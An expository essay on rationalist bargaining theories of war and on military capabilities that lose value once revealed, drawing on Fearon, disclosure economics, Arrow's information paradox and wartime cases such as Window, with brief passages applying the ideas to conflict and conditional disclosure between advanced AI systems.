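# Capabilities that lose their value when revealed

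## Bargaining, hidden strength and the costs of fighting

A secrecy-dependent capability is one that becomes less useful to its holder once the opponent knows how it works. A flaw in an enemy's software is useful until the enemy finds and repairs it. A weapon with a cheap countermeasure works until the other side builds the countermeasure, and a surprise attack works only on people who do not expect it. In negotiations, the terms of a settlement usually reflect what each party could take by force, so a strong party has good reason to reveal its strength. But a party whose strength depends on secrecy may be unable to do that without losing some of its strength, and the two sides may end up fighting although both would have preferred to settle. This reasoning rests on a theory of bargaining that political scientists developed to explain why wars happen.

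### Why war is a puzzle

The two sides in a war could have agreed on the same result beforehand and kept everything the fighting destroyed. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist Fearon (1995), is the standard modern statement of this puzzle. Many older explanations show only that each side expected to gain from fighting. Fearon argues that even when both sides expect to gain from war, there is still a deal that both would prefer.

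Suppose that A and B dispute a stretch of land worth 100. War costs each of them 10, the winner takes all the land, and both know that B would win with probability 0.7. B can expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a war, and A can expect 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. These add up to 80 because the war costs the two sides 20 in total. Any division that gives B between 60 and 80 therefore leaves both sides at least as well off as fighting would. Theorists call this set of divisions the bargaining range. In Fearon's general version, A wins with probability *p* and the two sides' costs, as shares of the prize, are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. A's share can lie anywhere from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so the width of the range is the sum of the two costs.

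If B would win with probability 0.3 instead, B can expect 20 from a war and A can expect 60, so both prefer a settlement that gives B between 20 and 40 to a war. The weaker B gets a worse deal but has no more reason to fight than the stronger one. IGCC (2025), a research institute at the University of California, likewise concludes in an essay on the theory that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war.

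Fearon's proof assumes that there is a true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. It also assumes that neither side likes risk enough to turn down half the prize for an even chance at all or nothing, and that the prize can be divided. The last assumption looks the weakest, since some prizes, such as a throne, can't be split. Fearon replies that parties can nearly always pay each other in money or give way on some other issue. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts among families. Where leaders really cannot divide a prize, he suspects that domestic politics stops them.

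### The gamble on a weak opponent

So something has to stop the two sides from finding the range or agreeing on a point inside it. One candidate is private information, something one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight and the other does not. Fearon borrows an argument from the economist John Harsanyi that two fully rational parties with the same evidence should arrive at the same odds, so if they disagree about who would win, at least one must know something the other doesn't. (Fearon finds it entirely plausible that two general staffs might read the same facts differently because war is complicated, but he counts this as a limit on rationality.) Disagreement can eliminate the range altogether. If A and B were each certain of winning, each would demand 90 of the 100.

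Much less than that can start a war, though. Suppose B knows whether it is weak (a 0.3 chance of winning) or strong (0.7), but A doesn't. A makes one final offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war. A weak B accepts any offer of at least 20, and a strong B any offer of at least 60. Only offers of 20 and 60 make sense for A, because anything in between still leads a strong B to fight and gives a weak B more than it needs to accept.

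| A's offer to B | If B is weak | If B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | B accepts, A keeps 40 | B accepts, A keeps 40 |
| 20 | B accepts, A keeps 80 | B fights, A can expect 20 |

A believes B is weak with probability *w*. The low offer is worth 80*w* + 20(1 − *w*) to A, and the generous offer is worth 40 for certain. The low offer is better when 60*w* is more than 20, which means *w* is above one third. A then offers 20, and B fights if it is strong.

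At *w* = 0.4, the low offer is worth 44 to A, so A accepts a 60 percent chance of war for an expected gain of 4. Slantchev (2005), in a set of lecture notes called *Causes of War*, stresses that this is not a blunder. A knowingly takes the risk because the generous offer, though certain to keep the peace, might give a weak opponent far more than it needed. Theorists call this the risk-return trade-off. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, by Slantchev and Tarar, gives the general rule. A makes the generous offer only if it thinks the probability that B is strong is higher than *g* / (*g* + *c*), where *g* is the gap between a strong and a weak opponent's chances of winning and *c* is the two sides' combined costs of war. Here that is 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds, which matches the one-third chance that B is weak given above. A therefore takes fewer risks as the costs of war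 rise, and more as the gap between weak and strong widens.

One objection is that A should make a second offer after B refuses 20, because A then knows that B is strong, and A would rather give up 60 and keep 40 than fight for an expected 20. But a weak B who expected a second offer would refuse the first one too. Slantchev and Tarar, replying to critics who raised this objection, also work out what happens if the side content with the status quo can answer every refusal with more talks. There is no war in this version of the model, but the contented side never concedes anything because a refusal no longer carries any threat, and its opponent does worse than it would have done by fighting. They add that the objection depends on there being only two kinds of opponent. If B might also be of middling strength, A can still reasonably bet after a refusal that B is not the strongest kind.

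The single final offer does affect the result. In *Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008) found that the gamble was the only possible outcome in a well-known model because one side held all the bargaining leverage. When both sides have leverage, some outcomes without the gamble become possible.

In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay examined whether any procedure, including mediation and any sequence of offers, could guarantee peace if either side may always walk away and fight. The answer depends on what is hidden. If both sides know that B would win with probability 0.7, and only the costs of fighting are private, a mediator can propose 70 for B and 30 for A, and each side prefers that to war whatever its costs are. When B's strength is hidden, there may be no split that works in every case. In the example, both sides prefer a settlement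 to war if B gets 20 to 40 when weak or 60 to 80 when strong, and these ranges do not overlap. Fey and Ramsay prove that when the costs of war are low enough relative to the uncertainty about strength, no procedure can guarantee peace.

Their condition is easy to work out for A and B. A guaranteed peace has to give strong B at least 60. Weak B can copy whatever strong B does in the negotiations, so it also gets at least 60, and A is left with at most 40. But A can expect 60*w* + 20(1 − *w*) from going to war, which is more than 40 once *w* is above one half. So if A puts the chance of a weak B between one third and one half, A would risk war with a low offer if left to make the final one, and a mediator proposing 60 for B could prevent this. Above one half, no mediator can guarantee peace unless an outsider adds money to the amount being divided.

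### Why words do not help, and what does

Telling A that it is strong doesn't help strong B, because weak B would make the same claim. Weak B gets 60 instead of 20 if A believes it and loses nothing if A doesn't. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the claim and makes the same offer as before. Game theorists call statements like this, which carry no penalty, cheap talk. Fearon proves this result for a version in which A is unsure about B's costs of fighting. As long as A does not pick its demands at random, B's announcement changes neither the demand nor the risk of war.

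True warnings can also be discounted, as one was in the crisis of July 1914. On 18 July the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told Germany's ambassador to Russia that his country could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. Russia meant it, but in Fearon's account the warning did little to change minds in Berlin, because Russian leaders would have had reason to issue it even if they were bluffing.

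A can learn whether B is strong only if a strong B does something that a weak B would not or could not do. Costly signals are actions that a weak B would not take. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, stationing forces abroad and making public threats that would hurt a leader politically at home if they proved empty. Fighting can also be a costly signal. In one of Slantchev's examples, B gets $2.5 billion if A comes to believe that it is strong, and each battle costs a weak B $500 million but a strong B only $100 million. After five battles a weak B would have spent the whole $2.5 billion, so if B is still fighting, A can conclude that it is strong. Costly signals use up part of what the parties were trying to save, and those that work by creating a danger of war sometimes lead to war.

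Credible disclosure, which comes under "could not", means showing private information in a way that a party without it could not fake. If B's strength is a large stock of missiles, B can let A's inspectors count them, and a weak B has no missiles to show. Fey and Ramsay's result does not apply here because it assumes that a weak side can imitate a strong one in every respect. After seeing the missiles, A offers 60 and keeps 40, instead of the 20 it would have had after a war. As long as A makes the final offer, strong B gets 60 with or without a war, so A gains the whole 20 saved by not fighting. If the two split the saving equally, B gets 70 and so has its own reason to let the inspectors in. Where every party can show such evidence, even silence becomes informative, through a chain of reasoning economists call unraveling.

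Fearon notes that this problem between states has an exact parallel in the economics of lawsuits. Each party knows things about its own case that the other does not, so they pay for a trial they could have avoided by settling.

The other main cause of war he identifies is the inability to commit. Two sides may know everything about each other and still fight, because one of them will have reason to break any deal they make later. For instance, a declining power may attack a rising one now because nobody can hold the rising power to promises it made while it was weak.

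Fearon is cautious about how often hidden capability has led to war. If it were a frequent cause, leaders facing a stubborn opponent should conclude that the opponent is stronger than they thought and lower their estimate of their own chances of winning. He knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis, although leaders very often revise their view of how willing an opponent is to fight. This counts against hidden capability as an explanation for most wars. It may count for less when the other side has never imagined the hidden strength, because a leader who does not suspect a secret weapon will probably attribute the opponent's stubbornness to a willingness to fight.

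### When the proof uses up the strength

The missiles in the earlier example are just as dangerous after A has counted them. Suppose instead that strong B owes its whole advantage to a flaw in the software of A's air defences. To prove its strength, B shows A the flaw. A repairs it within the week, B's chance of winning drops from 0.7 to 0.3, and A offers 20. B would have done better to keep the flaw secret and fight, with an expected value of 60. Fearon remarks that before its 1904 war with Russia, Japan could not explain its plan for winning without endangering that plan.

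In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies Fearon's causes of war to advanced AI systems and distinguishes what a party in B's position knows about its chance of winning from what it knows about the secret technology behind that chance. A needs to know only B's chance of winning to make an offer that B will accept. If B could prove that chance without revealing the technology, the old argument would hold and the two could settle, but Clifton warns that restricting disclosure in this way may be difficult. Without that restriction, proving B's strength could reduce it.

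## What makes a capability lose value when it is revealed

A capability depends on secrecy to the extent that it is worth less to its holder in a fight once the opponent knows how it works and has had time to respond. B's missiles lose no value when A inspects them, while the flaw in A's air defences loses all its value to B. Other capabilities fall in between. If A could protect only some of its radars, and B's chance of winning fell from 0.7 to 0.6 instead of to 0.3, B would lose a quarter of its advantage.

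The political scientists Green and Long (2017) similarly point out in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that a new tank or missile still works after an enemy learns about it, whereas what they call a clandestine capability may not work at all. In their later article *Conceal or Reveal?*, they write more mildly that opponents may be able to "attenuate" the advantage. The milder version covers more cases, because many capabilities keep some of their value after they are revealed.

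The comparison has to be about a capability's worth in a fight, not as a deterrent. In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove*, the film that gave Green and Long their title, the Soviet Union has built a Doomsday Machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks, but has not yet told anyone. Secrecy makes the machine useless as a deterrent, but the machine would work just as well if everyone knew about it, so it is secret without being secrecy-dependent. Many real military secrets are probably like this, and their holders could reveal them without losing much.

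A revealed capability also loses its value more slowly when the opponent needs longer to counter it. If A takes a week to repair its software, B can still use the flaw for most of that week. If A has to replace its radars, B may keep its advantage for years after A learns of it.

### Repair, countermeasures, avoidance and copying

An opponent that learns of a flaw can repair it. Green and Long give the example of alleged American efforts to disable North Korean missiles before launch with cyber and electronic attacks. If North Korean engineers knew which weaknesses these attacks exploited, they could remove them. An older example is CANOPY WING, an American programme of the early 1980s that Green and Long know of from East German intelligence sources. It could supposedly interfere with Soviet military command, including control of the nuclear forces. The United States gave no hint of it,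 apparently because the Soviets could have fixed the problem fairly easily, and they may have done so for their nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. The evidence for both programmes is thin, but the reasoning is simple. The opponent owns the flawed system, so it needs nobody's permission to fix the flaw and may be able to fix it completely. The most familiar capabilities of this kind are zero-day exploits, which attack software flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.

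An opponent that can't remove a weakness may be able to build a countermeasure. The Soviet Union made its submarines quieter after a spy ring revealed that the United States could track them. A better documented example is the German night bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941, when bombers found their targets by following radio beams sent from the Continent. R. V. Jones, the physicist responsible for British scientific intelligence, described the contest in a 1947 lecture that appears in the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*. One German system, the Y Apparatus, used a single beam and measured by radio how far along it a bomber had flown. An anonymous letter-writer had told the British in late 1939 that Germany was experimenting with such a method. Jones guessed that the Y Apparatus would use it, which gave the British several months to prepare, and they jammed the system the first time the Germans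 relied on it to mark a target.

An opponent can also avoid the threat, as a convoy does when it hears of an ambush and takes another road. German airmen did this with an earlier German beam system called Knickebein. In the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003), the historian Alfred Price reports that the British jammers were too weak to drown out the beams, so the airmen could usually hear the signal without trouble. But they realised from the jamming that the British knew where the beams were. Most crews refused to follow the beams over enemy territory because they feared that night fighters would be waiting along them.

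The RAF had tried such ambushes a few times and failed. When it jammed the beams, it gave away the knowledge that made an ambush possible, but it still gained overall because German crews gave up a good navigational aid to escape a threat that barely existed. Avoidance hurts the holder of a secret most when the target loses little by it. Jones gives the jammers more direct credit than Price does, and recalls that many bombs aimed at London fell in open country. Price relies on what airmen remembered long afterwards, but the two accounts are compatible, since a crew that leaves the beam is also more likely to miss.

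Copying differs from the other responses because the holder's weapon may still work as well as before, but the opponent may use the same method against the holder's own forces. If the holder has the weakness that the weapon exploits, a copied weapon can leave the holder worse off than if it had never had the weapon. Britain and Germany both faced this problem in the Second World War with a weapon made of paper and metal foil.

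### Window

The weapon the British called Window consisted of metallised strips that bomber crews threw out in bundles. Each strip was cut to about half the wavelength of the radar it was meant to confuse. Jack Furner, an RAF navigator at the time, writes in the Royal Air Force Historical Society journal that 2,000 strips looked like a heavy bomber to the operator of a Würzburg, the radar that directed German anti-aircraft guns, searchlights and some of the night fighters.

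The British chiefs of staff agreed to use Window in April 1942. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, then pointed out that it would also affect the radar on British night fighters, and the chiefs withdrew their permission for fear that German bombers would use the foil strips over Britain. Germany had thought of the same device, which it called Düppel, and according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* held back for the same reason. According to a wartime German document cited in *Düppel considerations*, a web page on the history of German radar, on 29 October 1942 a section of the German air ministry called for immediate work on a defence, and on 6 January 1943 a test station reported on the problem. The station proposed distinguishing fast aircraft from drifting foil by the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when the object is moving.

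By then British intelligence was certain that the Germans understood the principle. The secret was also leaking at home, where airmen gossiped about Window and the *Daily Mirror* printed a cartoon inspired by it. The British still waited another nine months, partly because in April 1943 the factories were making too few strips, of the wrong size, and partly because they wanted to invade Sicily first. But much of the delay came from fear of what German bombers would do with Window, even though Germany had few bombers left by 1943. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, estimated that using Window between April and mid-July 1943 might have saved 230 British bombers, while German use of it might have saved 16 German ones. Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, was still worried at the final meeting on 15 July, and Churchill took personal responsibility for the decision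 to go ahead.

On the night of 24 July 1943, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg, and their crews dropped a bundle of Window every minute. Searchlights waved about aimlessly, and the British heard confused German controllers over the radio. Twelve bombers, or 1.5 percent, failed to return, when the normal loss rate was about 5 percent. The series of raids that began that night killed tens of thousands of people in the city.

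The Germans began to adapt within days. During the second Window raid on Hamburg, three nights after the first, their controllers had mostly stopped trying to guide fighters to individual bombers and were instead broadcasting the course and height of the whole bomber stream. The British lost 17 aircraft that night and about 30 on the next raid two nights later. In August they lost 40 of 600 over the rocket research station at Peenemünde.

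Window still had some value after it was revealed. From the first Hamburg raid to mid-November, British losses in major raids on Germany averaged 4.1 percent, compared with 4.7 percent in the preceding campaign against the Ruhr. The comparison is rough because many of the new targets had weaker gun defences but were deeper inside Germany. Bomber crews kept dropping the strips until the end of the war, even though the strips were no longer secret.

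The German copying that the British had feared did little harm. German bombers dropped their own strips over Britain from October 1943, but there were too few bombers for this to matter much. A raid on the Italian port of Bari that December, in which the strips deceived Allied radar, was more successful. How much copying harms the inventor depends on the forces the copier has available to use the method, and the British gave this too little weight for most of the delay. After October 1942, when they no longer had a secret to protect, they were also relying on a restraint that neither side had agreed to and hoping that Germany would not break it first.

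### How much the opponent has to learn

An opponent may learn only that a capability exists, or also what it can do, or even how it works. Holmes (2020), reviewing *Conceal or Reveal?* in *Article Review 145*, argues that the choice between concealing and revealing is not all or nothing, because a navy could convince others that it can hit ships from a certain distance while hiding the technical details of the missile and its sensors. Whether such partial disclosure is safe depends on how much an opponent must learn before the capability loses its value.

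| Capability | Disclosure that takes most of the value | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in A's software | Method | A can repair the flaw once it knows where it is |
| Y Apparatus | Method | A jammer has to match the signal |
| Ambush along a beam | Existence | Crews can stay off the beam without knowing anything about the fighters |
| Window | Method | Anyone who understands the strips can make them and look for a defence |

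It isn't always possible to reveal only as much as intended. If B proves that it can switch off A's radars, A learns which software to examine, and even learning that a flaw exists somewhere gives A a reason to search for it. A simple method is especially hard to hide. Airforce Technology, a trade publication, reasonably points out that an adversary needs to know less to neutralise a technology than to copy it. Window was an exception, because copying the strips was easier than building a radar that could ignore them.

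Knowing part of a method may also be of no use. When German bombers attacked Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940, a British jammer was working against another beam system, the X Apparatus. Price thinks the jammer was probably on the right frequency, but its signal carried a tone of 1,500 hertz instead of the 2,000 the Germans used, so filters in the German receivers blocked it. The British corrected the tone, and Jones dates the defeat of the system to January 1941. But in the German unit's raid reports, Price found only four occasions when jamming had worked, one in December 1940 and the others in March and May 1941. A German officer explained to him that the Germans switched on decoy beams early and the real ones only a few minutes before the first bombers arrived. A holder can therefore sometimes protect a method by giving the opponent something false to work on. Green and Long describe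 American deception about stealth aircraft in similar terms.

### Using a capability and hiding a weakness

Using a capability often reveals something about it, but either can happen without the other. B can show A the flaw without attacking, or exploit it in a way that A mistakes for an ordinary breakdown, so that A learns nothing. Revealing a capability achieves something only if the opponent changes its behaviour, whereas using it does damage even if the opponent doesn't understand what happened.

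The Germans already knew how Window worked before the Hamburg raid. The raid showed them that Britain had decided to use it and gave their controllers practice in coping with it. Complete secrecy can also keep crews from practising with a weapon under realistic conditions, and Holmes warns that a weapon is likely to disappoint in action without such practice. A secret capability may therefore be worth less before disclosure than its designers believe.

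Secrecy about a strength also differs from secrecy about a weakness. An opponent who doesn't know about B's strength will underestimate B, and B would like to correct the mistake if it could do so safely. But B is happy to be overestimated by an opponent who doesn't know about its weakness. When B refuses to let inspectors in, A can't tell whether B is hiding a strength or a weakness. The same secret can also involve both. Window was a strength against German radar, but anyone who understood it could also see the weakness in British radar.

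A missile submarine depends on hiding, but it is not secrecy-dependent in the sense used here. It is one of the best-known deterrents, and its owner can reveal that it exists, how many missiles it carries and how far they fly, and lose very little. The owner hides the submarine's position, which is a weakness because an enemy who knew it could attack. Even a leaked position is soon out of date. A secret technique for tracking the submarine, however, would be secrecy-dependent.

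A nuclear test shows that a country has a working device and what it can do, and a country without one could not fake the explosion. Rivals who measure the blast learn almost nothing that would help them stop the next bomb. The country uses up one device and shows others that such a device is possible, but this loss is small compared with what it keeps. It would lose more by publishing the design, because other countries could copy it. Secrecy therefore matters for nuclear weapons mainly because it makes copying harder, and a test leaves most of the information needed to copy them secret.

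A bluff fails the definition for a different reason. There is no capability behind it, so it is worth nothing in a fight whether or not the opponent knows, although exposure does destroy its value as a threat. A bluff can be hard to tell from a real secret because in both cases the party refuses to show how it would win. Green and Long expect an adversary to disbelieve anyone who merely claims to be able to turn off its missiles. In *Dr. Strangelove*, an American general wrongly dismisses the Doomsday Machine as a trick.

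### Arrow's information paradox

Inventors face a similar problem when they try to sell their ideas. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) gave this as one reason to doubt that competitive markets would produce enough new knowledge. Suppose an engineer has found a cheaper way to make steel and offers it to a steel company. The company can't tell what the method is worth until the engineer explains it, but by then it has the method and no longer needs to pay.

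The paradox disappears if the engineer has a secure property right, such as a patent, because the company then has to pay to use the method even after seeing it. Arrow thought the law could provide such a right only in part. It is hard to say where one piece of information ends and another begins, and any productive use of information reveals some of it. A buyer with no better guide may base an offer on the average past value of similar information, and so offer too little for an unusually good method.

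B is in much the same position when it considers showing A the flaw. Once A has seen the flaw, it can repair it without owing B anything, and no court will stop A from fixing its own software. If B shows nothing, A has to judge B's claim by how often such claims turn out to be true, so it treats a strong B the same as a bluffer. That rate is less reliable for A than for the steel company, because a government sees far fewer secret weapons than a company sees inventions.

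In both cases, disclosure also benefits the group but not the one who discloses. Arrow observed that once information exists, it is efficient to give it to everyone free, apart from the cost of passing it on, but this leaves the inventor without a reward. If strong B reveals its flaw, the two sides are together 20 better off because they avoid a war, but B ends up with less than it could expect from fighting.

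The two cases differ in what the other party needs to know. The steel company must eventually learn the method, because that is what it is buying. A needs to learn only B's chance of winning, the distinction that Clifton drew, and a settlement can leave the flaw in place. B may therefore be able to avoid the engineer's problem, if it can find evidence of its strength that does not lead A to the flaw.

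After a careless disclosure, the engineer can still make cheaper steel, though now with a competitor, whereas B can no longer use a flaw that A has repaired. Window was like the steel invention in this respect, since British crews could still drop it after the Germans had copied it. The consequences of disbelief differ too. A steel company that turns down an invention it has not seen goes on making steel as before, but if A wrongly dismisses a strong B's claim, the result is a war that leaves A worse off than a settlement would have.

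## Why a strong party may not show its strength

A can learn something even when B shows it nothing. If strong parties could easily prove their strength, A would suspect that any B that offered no proof was weak. Two economists formalized this reasoning in 1981. By their argument, hidden strength should not cause wars as long as the strong can prove it without putting themselves at a disadvantage.

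### How silence comes to mean weakness

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a merchant selling boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, the buyer can't see inside, and the merchant may keep quiet about the number but may not lie. Suppose the merchant promises at least six apples on the label. The buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a merchant with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty. The merchant gains nothing from a vague label, so he may as well state the exact number even when it is low.

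Milgrom reached the same result that year in *Good News and Bad News*, for a salesman who earns a commission and has several pieces of data about his product. He can leave any of them out but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever he leaves out is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

Smith gives a numerical example in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, in which students' grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students with at least 3.8 show their grades, the others average 2.9. An employer therefore treats every silent student as a 2.9, and those between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to show their grades. Once they do, the remaining silent students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 have a reason to show their grades too. This process, called unraveling, continues until only the very weakest students have nothing to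 gain from showing their grades. It doesn't stop earlier because the best student in any silent group is better than the group's average.

Clifton describes the same process for fighting strength. The strongest parties reveal their strength because weaker opponents will then give in without a fight. The next strongest can no longer pass for the strongest, so they do the same, and so on down. With only two kinds of B, there is a single step, and A and B never fight. Strong B lets A's inspectors count its missiles, A concludes that a B that refuses inspection is weak, and weak B accepts the 20 that A offers it.

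A can treat B's silence as a sign of weakness only if the evidence of strength is impossible to fake, as Grossman and Milgrom both assume, and A knows that a strong B would be able to show its strength. Smith describes Dye's 1985 model, in which some company managers have no news and can't prove it. Managers with bad news can hide among them, so investors can't assume that every silent manager has the worst news.

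Milgrom's buyer can check even a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". A could hardly check such a statement from B. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't confirm that B knows of no secret flaw it could exploit, so a weak B may be unable to prove that it is weak.

People may also conclude too little from silence. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes laboratory experiments on this by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin. Players with private information disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and the other players tended to overrate those who stayed silent. If A overestimated silent opponents in the same way, it would be more likely to make the generous offer, which would favour peace.

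B must also gain from being known as strong, and it doesn't if A makes the final offer. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses cases like this, where the other side, if fully informed, would leave the informed party with the least it would accept. By choosing what to disclose, the informed party can still do as well as if it had committed to a disclosure rule in advance. But it can also end up worse off than if it had no evidence to show.

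### When disclosure has a price

For secret weapons, the most important condition is that disclosure costs nothing. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Verrecchia (1983) dropped this condition. In the version Smith teaches, a company knows its own value and can prove it to investors for a fixed cost. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and the proof costs 10. If companies above some threshold *T* disclose, the silent ones are worth *T*/2 on average, and investors pay that for each of them. A company exactly at the threshold gets the same either way, so *T* − 10 = *T*/2, and *T* is 20.

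Companies worth less than 20 therefore stay silent, and investors pay 10 for each. A company worth 19 would like investors to know its value, but proving it would leave the company with 9. The threshold rises with the cost of proof, and once that cost reaches 50, no company discloses anything.

Disclosure costs seem to keep real companies silent too. Smith cites research on companies that black out parts of the contracts they have to file with regulators, and on managers who refuse to give amounts, places and dates when investors ask for them. These managers clearly have the information, so ignorance can't explain their silence. Smith thinks the cost of disclosure is the likelier reason.

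In this model only the weakest companies stay silent, because disclosure costs every company the same. Smith mentions a common criticism that the cost should depend on how good the news is. It surely does when strength depends on secrecy, because a B without secrets loses nothing by revealing what it has, while a B with an excellent secret may lose a great deal. The strongest may then stay silent along with the weakest. Smith also summarises a model by Wagenhofer (1990) in which better news about a company makes a rival more likely to take an action that harms it. In some equilibria of that model, only companies of middling value disclose.

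This mixture can be more dangerous than a world in which nobody can prove anything. Suppose A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B is weak, a 50 percent chance that B is strong because of its missiles, and a 20 percent chance that B is strong because of a secret flaw in A's air defences. Without inspections, the chance that B is weak is below one third, so A offers 60 and there is no war. Now suppose A's inspectors can count missiles, and B gets half of what peace saves if it proves its strength, which brings it to 70. If B has the missiles, it invites the inspectors in. If B stays silent, A now thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it is weak, and offers only 20. B then goes to war if its strength is the secret flaw, so inspections have raised the chance of war from zero to 20 percent.

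Jovanovic concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is good for society and that governments should subsidise sales made without disclosure, though he warned that this seemed to depend on special features of his model. The conclusion does not carry over to A and B. In Smith's version, disclosure doesn't change the average price that companies fetch, so they lose the money they spend on it, whereas B's disclosure saves the two sides 20 when it prevents a war.

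### What B gives up and what B saves

How much strength would B sacrifice for peace? Let *p* be strong B's chance of winning while its flaw is secret, and *q* its chance once A has seen the flaw and repaired what it can. If B stays silent and fights, it can expect 100*p* − 10. If it reveals the flaw, its threat to fight is worth only 100*q* − 10, but a settlement saves the 20 that a war would have cost the two sides, and B gets some share *a* of that saving. Revealing therefore brings B 100*q* − 10 + 20*a*. This is better than fighting only if

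100(*p* − *q*) < 20*a*.

The left side is the strength that B loses by disclosure, and the right side is B's part of the saving. With *p* at 0.70, war is worth 60 to B, which it can compare with what it would get by revealing the flaw:

| B's chance of winning after disclosure | A keeps the whole saving (*a* = 0) | Equal split (*a* = 1/2) | B gets the whole saving (*a* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
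| 0.65 | 55 | 65 | 75 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

If the two sides split the saving equally, B gains by revealing its capability when doing so lowers its chance of winning from 0.70 to 0.65, because it ends up with 65 instead of 60. If A can protect only some of its radars, B's chance falls to 0.60 and B breaks even. If the chance would fall to 0.50, B stays silent and fights. If A can repair the flaw completely, B's chance drops to 0.30, and B would rather stay silent and fight even if it could have the whole saving.

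The right side grows with the cost of war. If war cost each side 30 instead of 10, an equal split would be worth 30 to B, and B would accept a fall in its chance of winning from 0.70 to just above 0.40. Secrets should therefore cause wars mainly where the cost of war is low compared with the value of the secret.

All this assumes that silence leads to war, which happens when A makes the final offer and thinks the chance of a weak B is above one third. If A thinks the chance is lower, it offers 60, and a silent B gets the same 60 without fighting. B still stays silent, but its silence no longer does any harm.

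B might also hope to get more than 60 by staying silent. Suppose silence leads to war only with probability *r*, and otherwise to a settlement in which B keeps its full strength and gets its usual share of the saving. B then reveals the flaw only if 100(*p* − *q*) is less than 20*ar*, so the less likely war is, the less strength B will give up to avoid it. With an equal split and even odds of war, B would give up at most 5 points, so even with the fall to 0.65, it would do no better by revealing the flaw than by staying silent.

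If B's chance would fall to 0.50, both sides could still do better than war, which leaves B with 60 and A with 20. If A promised to give B 70 in return for seeing the flaw, each side would gain 10. But once A has seen and repaired the flaw, B can expect only 40 from a war, and A has no reason to keep the promise. The steel company in Arrow's paradox can likewise keep the engineer's method without paying for it. B keeps its secret because A can't bind itself, so the private information problem has become a commitment problem, which Fearon treats as a separate cause of war.

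### Inspectors who see too much

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which two countries fight even though the one with private information could disclose all of it. The example adapts Slantchev and Tarar's model, so it fits A and B closely. A makes a final offer, and only B knows whether B is weak or strong. B also has a weak point in one of two places, and A thinks the two equally likely. A can make a sneak attack on either place, whether or not there is a war. Attacking the right place helps A and hurts B, but attacking the wrong place hurts A more than attacking the right one would help it, so A won't attack while it has to guess. B can prove its strength only by admitting inspectors, who will also see where the weak point is.

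Suppose that if A's sneak attack succeeds, A gains 5 points and B loses 8, and that if A attacks the wrong place, A loses 6. A guess with even odds would lose A half a point on average. If a strong B admits the inspectors, A offers 60 and B accepts, but A then attacks the weak point they revealed and leaves B with 52. If B turns the inspectors away, and A thinks the chance that B is strong is below two thirds, A offers only 20. B then fights and can expect 60. Because 60 is more than 52, B keeps the inspectors out, and the two go to war.

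The result depends on who has the bargaining leverage. If the two sides split the saving equally, strong B gets 70 and loses 8 to the sneak attack. That leaves it with 62, more than the 60 it could expect from war, so it would let the inspectors in. B would keep them out only if the harm from what they learn exceeded its share of the saving. This is the condition derived above, with a different kind of loss on the left side.

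Here B exposes a weakness, but its army is as strong after the inspection as before. Clifton gives a version in which the inspectors would instead learn a secret military technology. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) suggest in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the paper, that advanced AI systems could face a similar difficulty. If a system can prove something about itself only by sharing its source code or all the parameters of a neural network, it may be unable to separate the part the other side needs to see from parts the other side could exploit. They also cite an example from economics in which a company leaves everyone worse off by hiding other information, because it doesn't want to reveal a secret technology.

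Unraveling returns if B can show its chance of winning and nothing else, a possibility Clifton raised. Disclosure then no longer weakens B, so *q* equals *p*, and any share of the saving is enough to make a strong B disclose its strength. A can therefore safely treat silence as a sign of weakness. A cryptographic proof is one conceivable way for B to prove its chance of winning without revealing its method.

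### Disclosing only to a party that is already committed

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure for cases in which B can't reveal its strength without also revealing its secret. Each party submits a commitment device, a fixed rule that takes the other party's rule as input and determines whether to disclose and what to do next. In their example, B's rule is to disclose everything if A's rule commits A to offering a strong B 70 and not exploiting the weak point, and to disclose nothing otherwise. B then gets 70 instead of 60, and A gets 30 instead of 20. Clifton describes a variant in which the two sides replace the war with a lottery that B wins with probability 0.7.

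A weak B can't profit by submitting the same rule, because the rule would reveal B's weakness, and A's rule gives a weak B only 30. This removes the obstacle Fey and Ramsay found, which was that no mediator in their model could stop a weak side from imitating a strong one.

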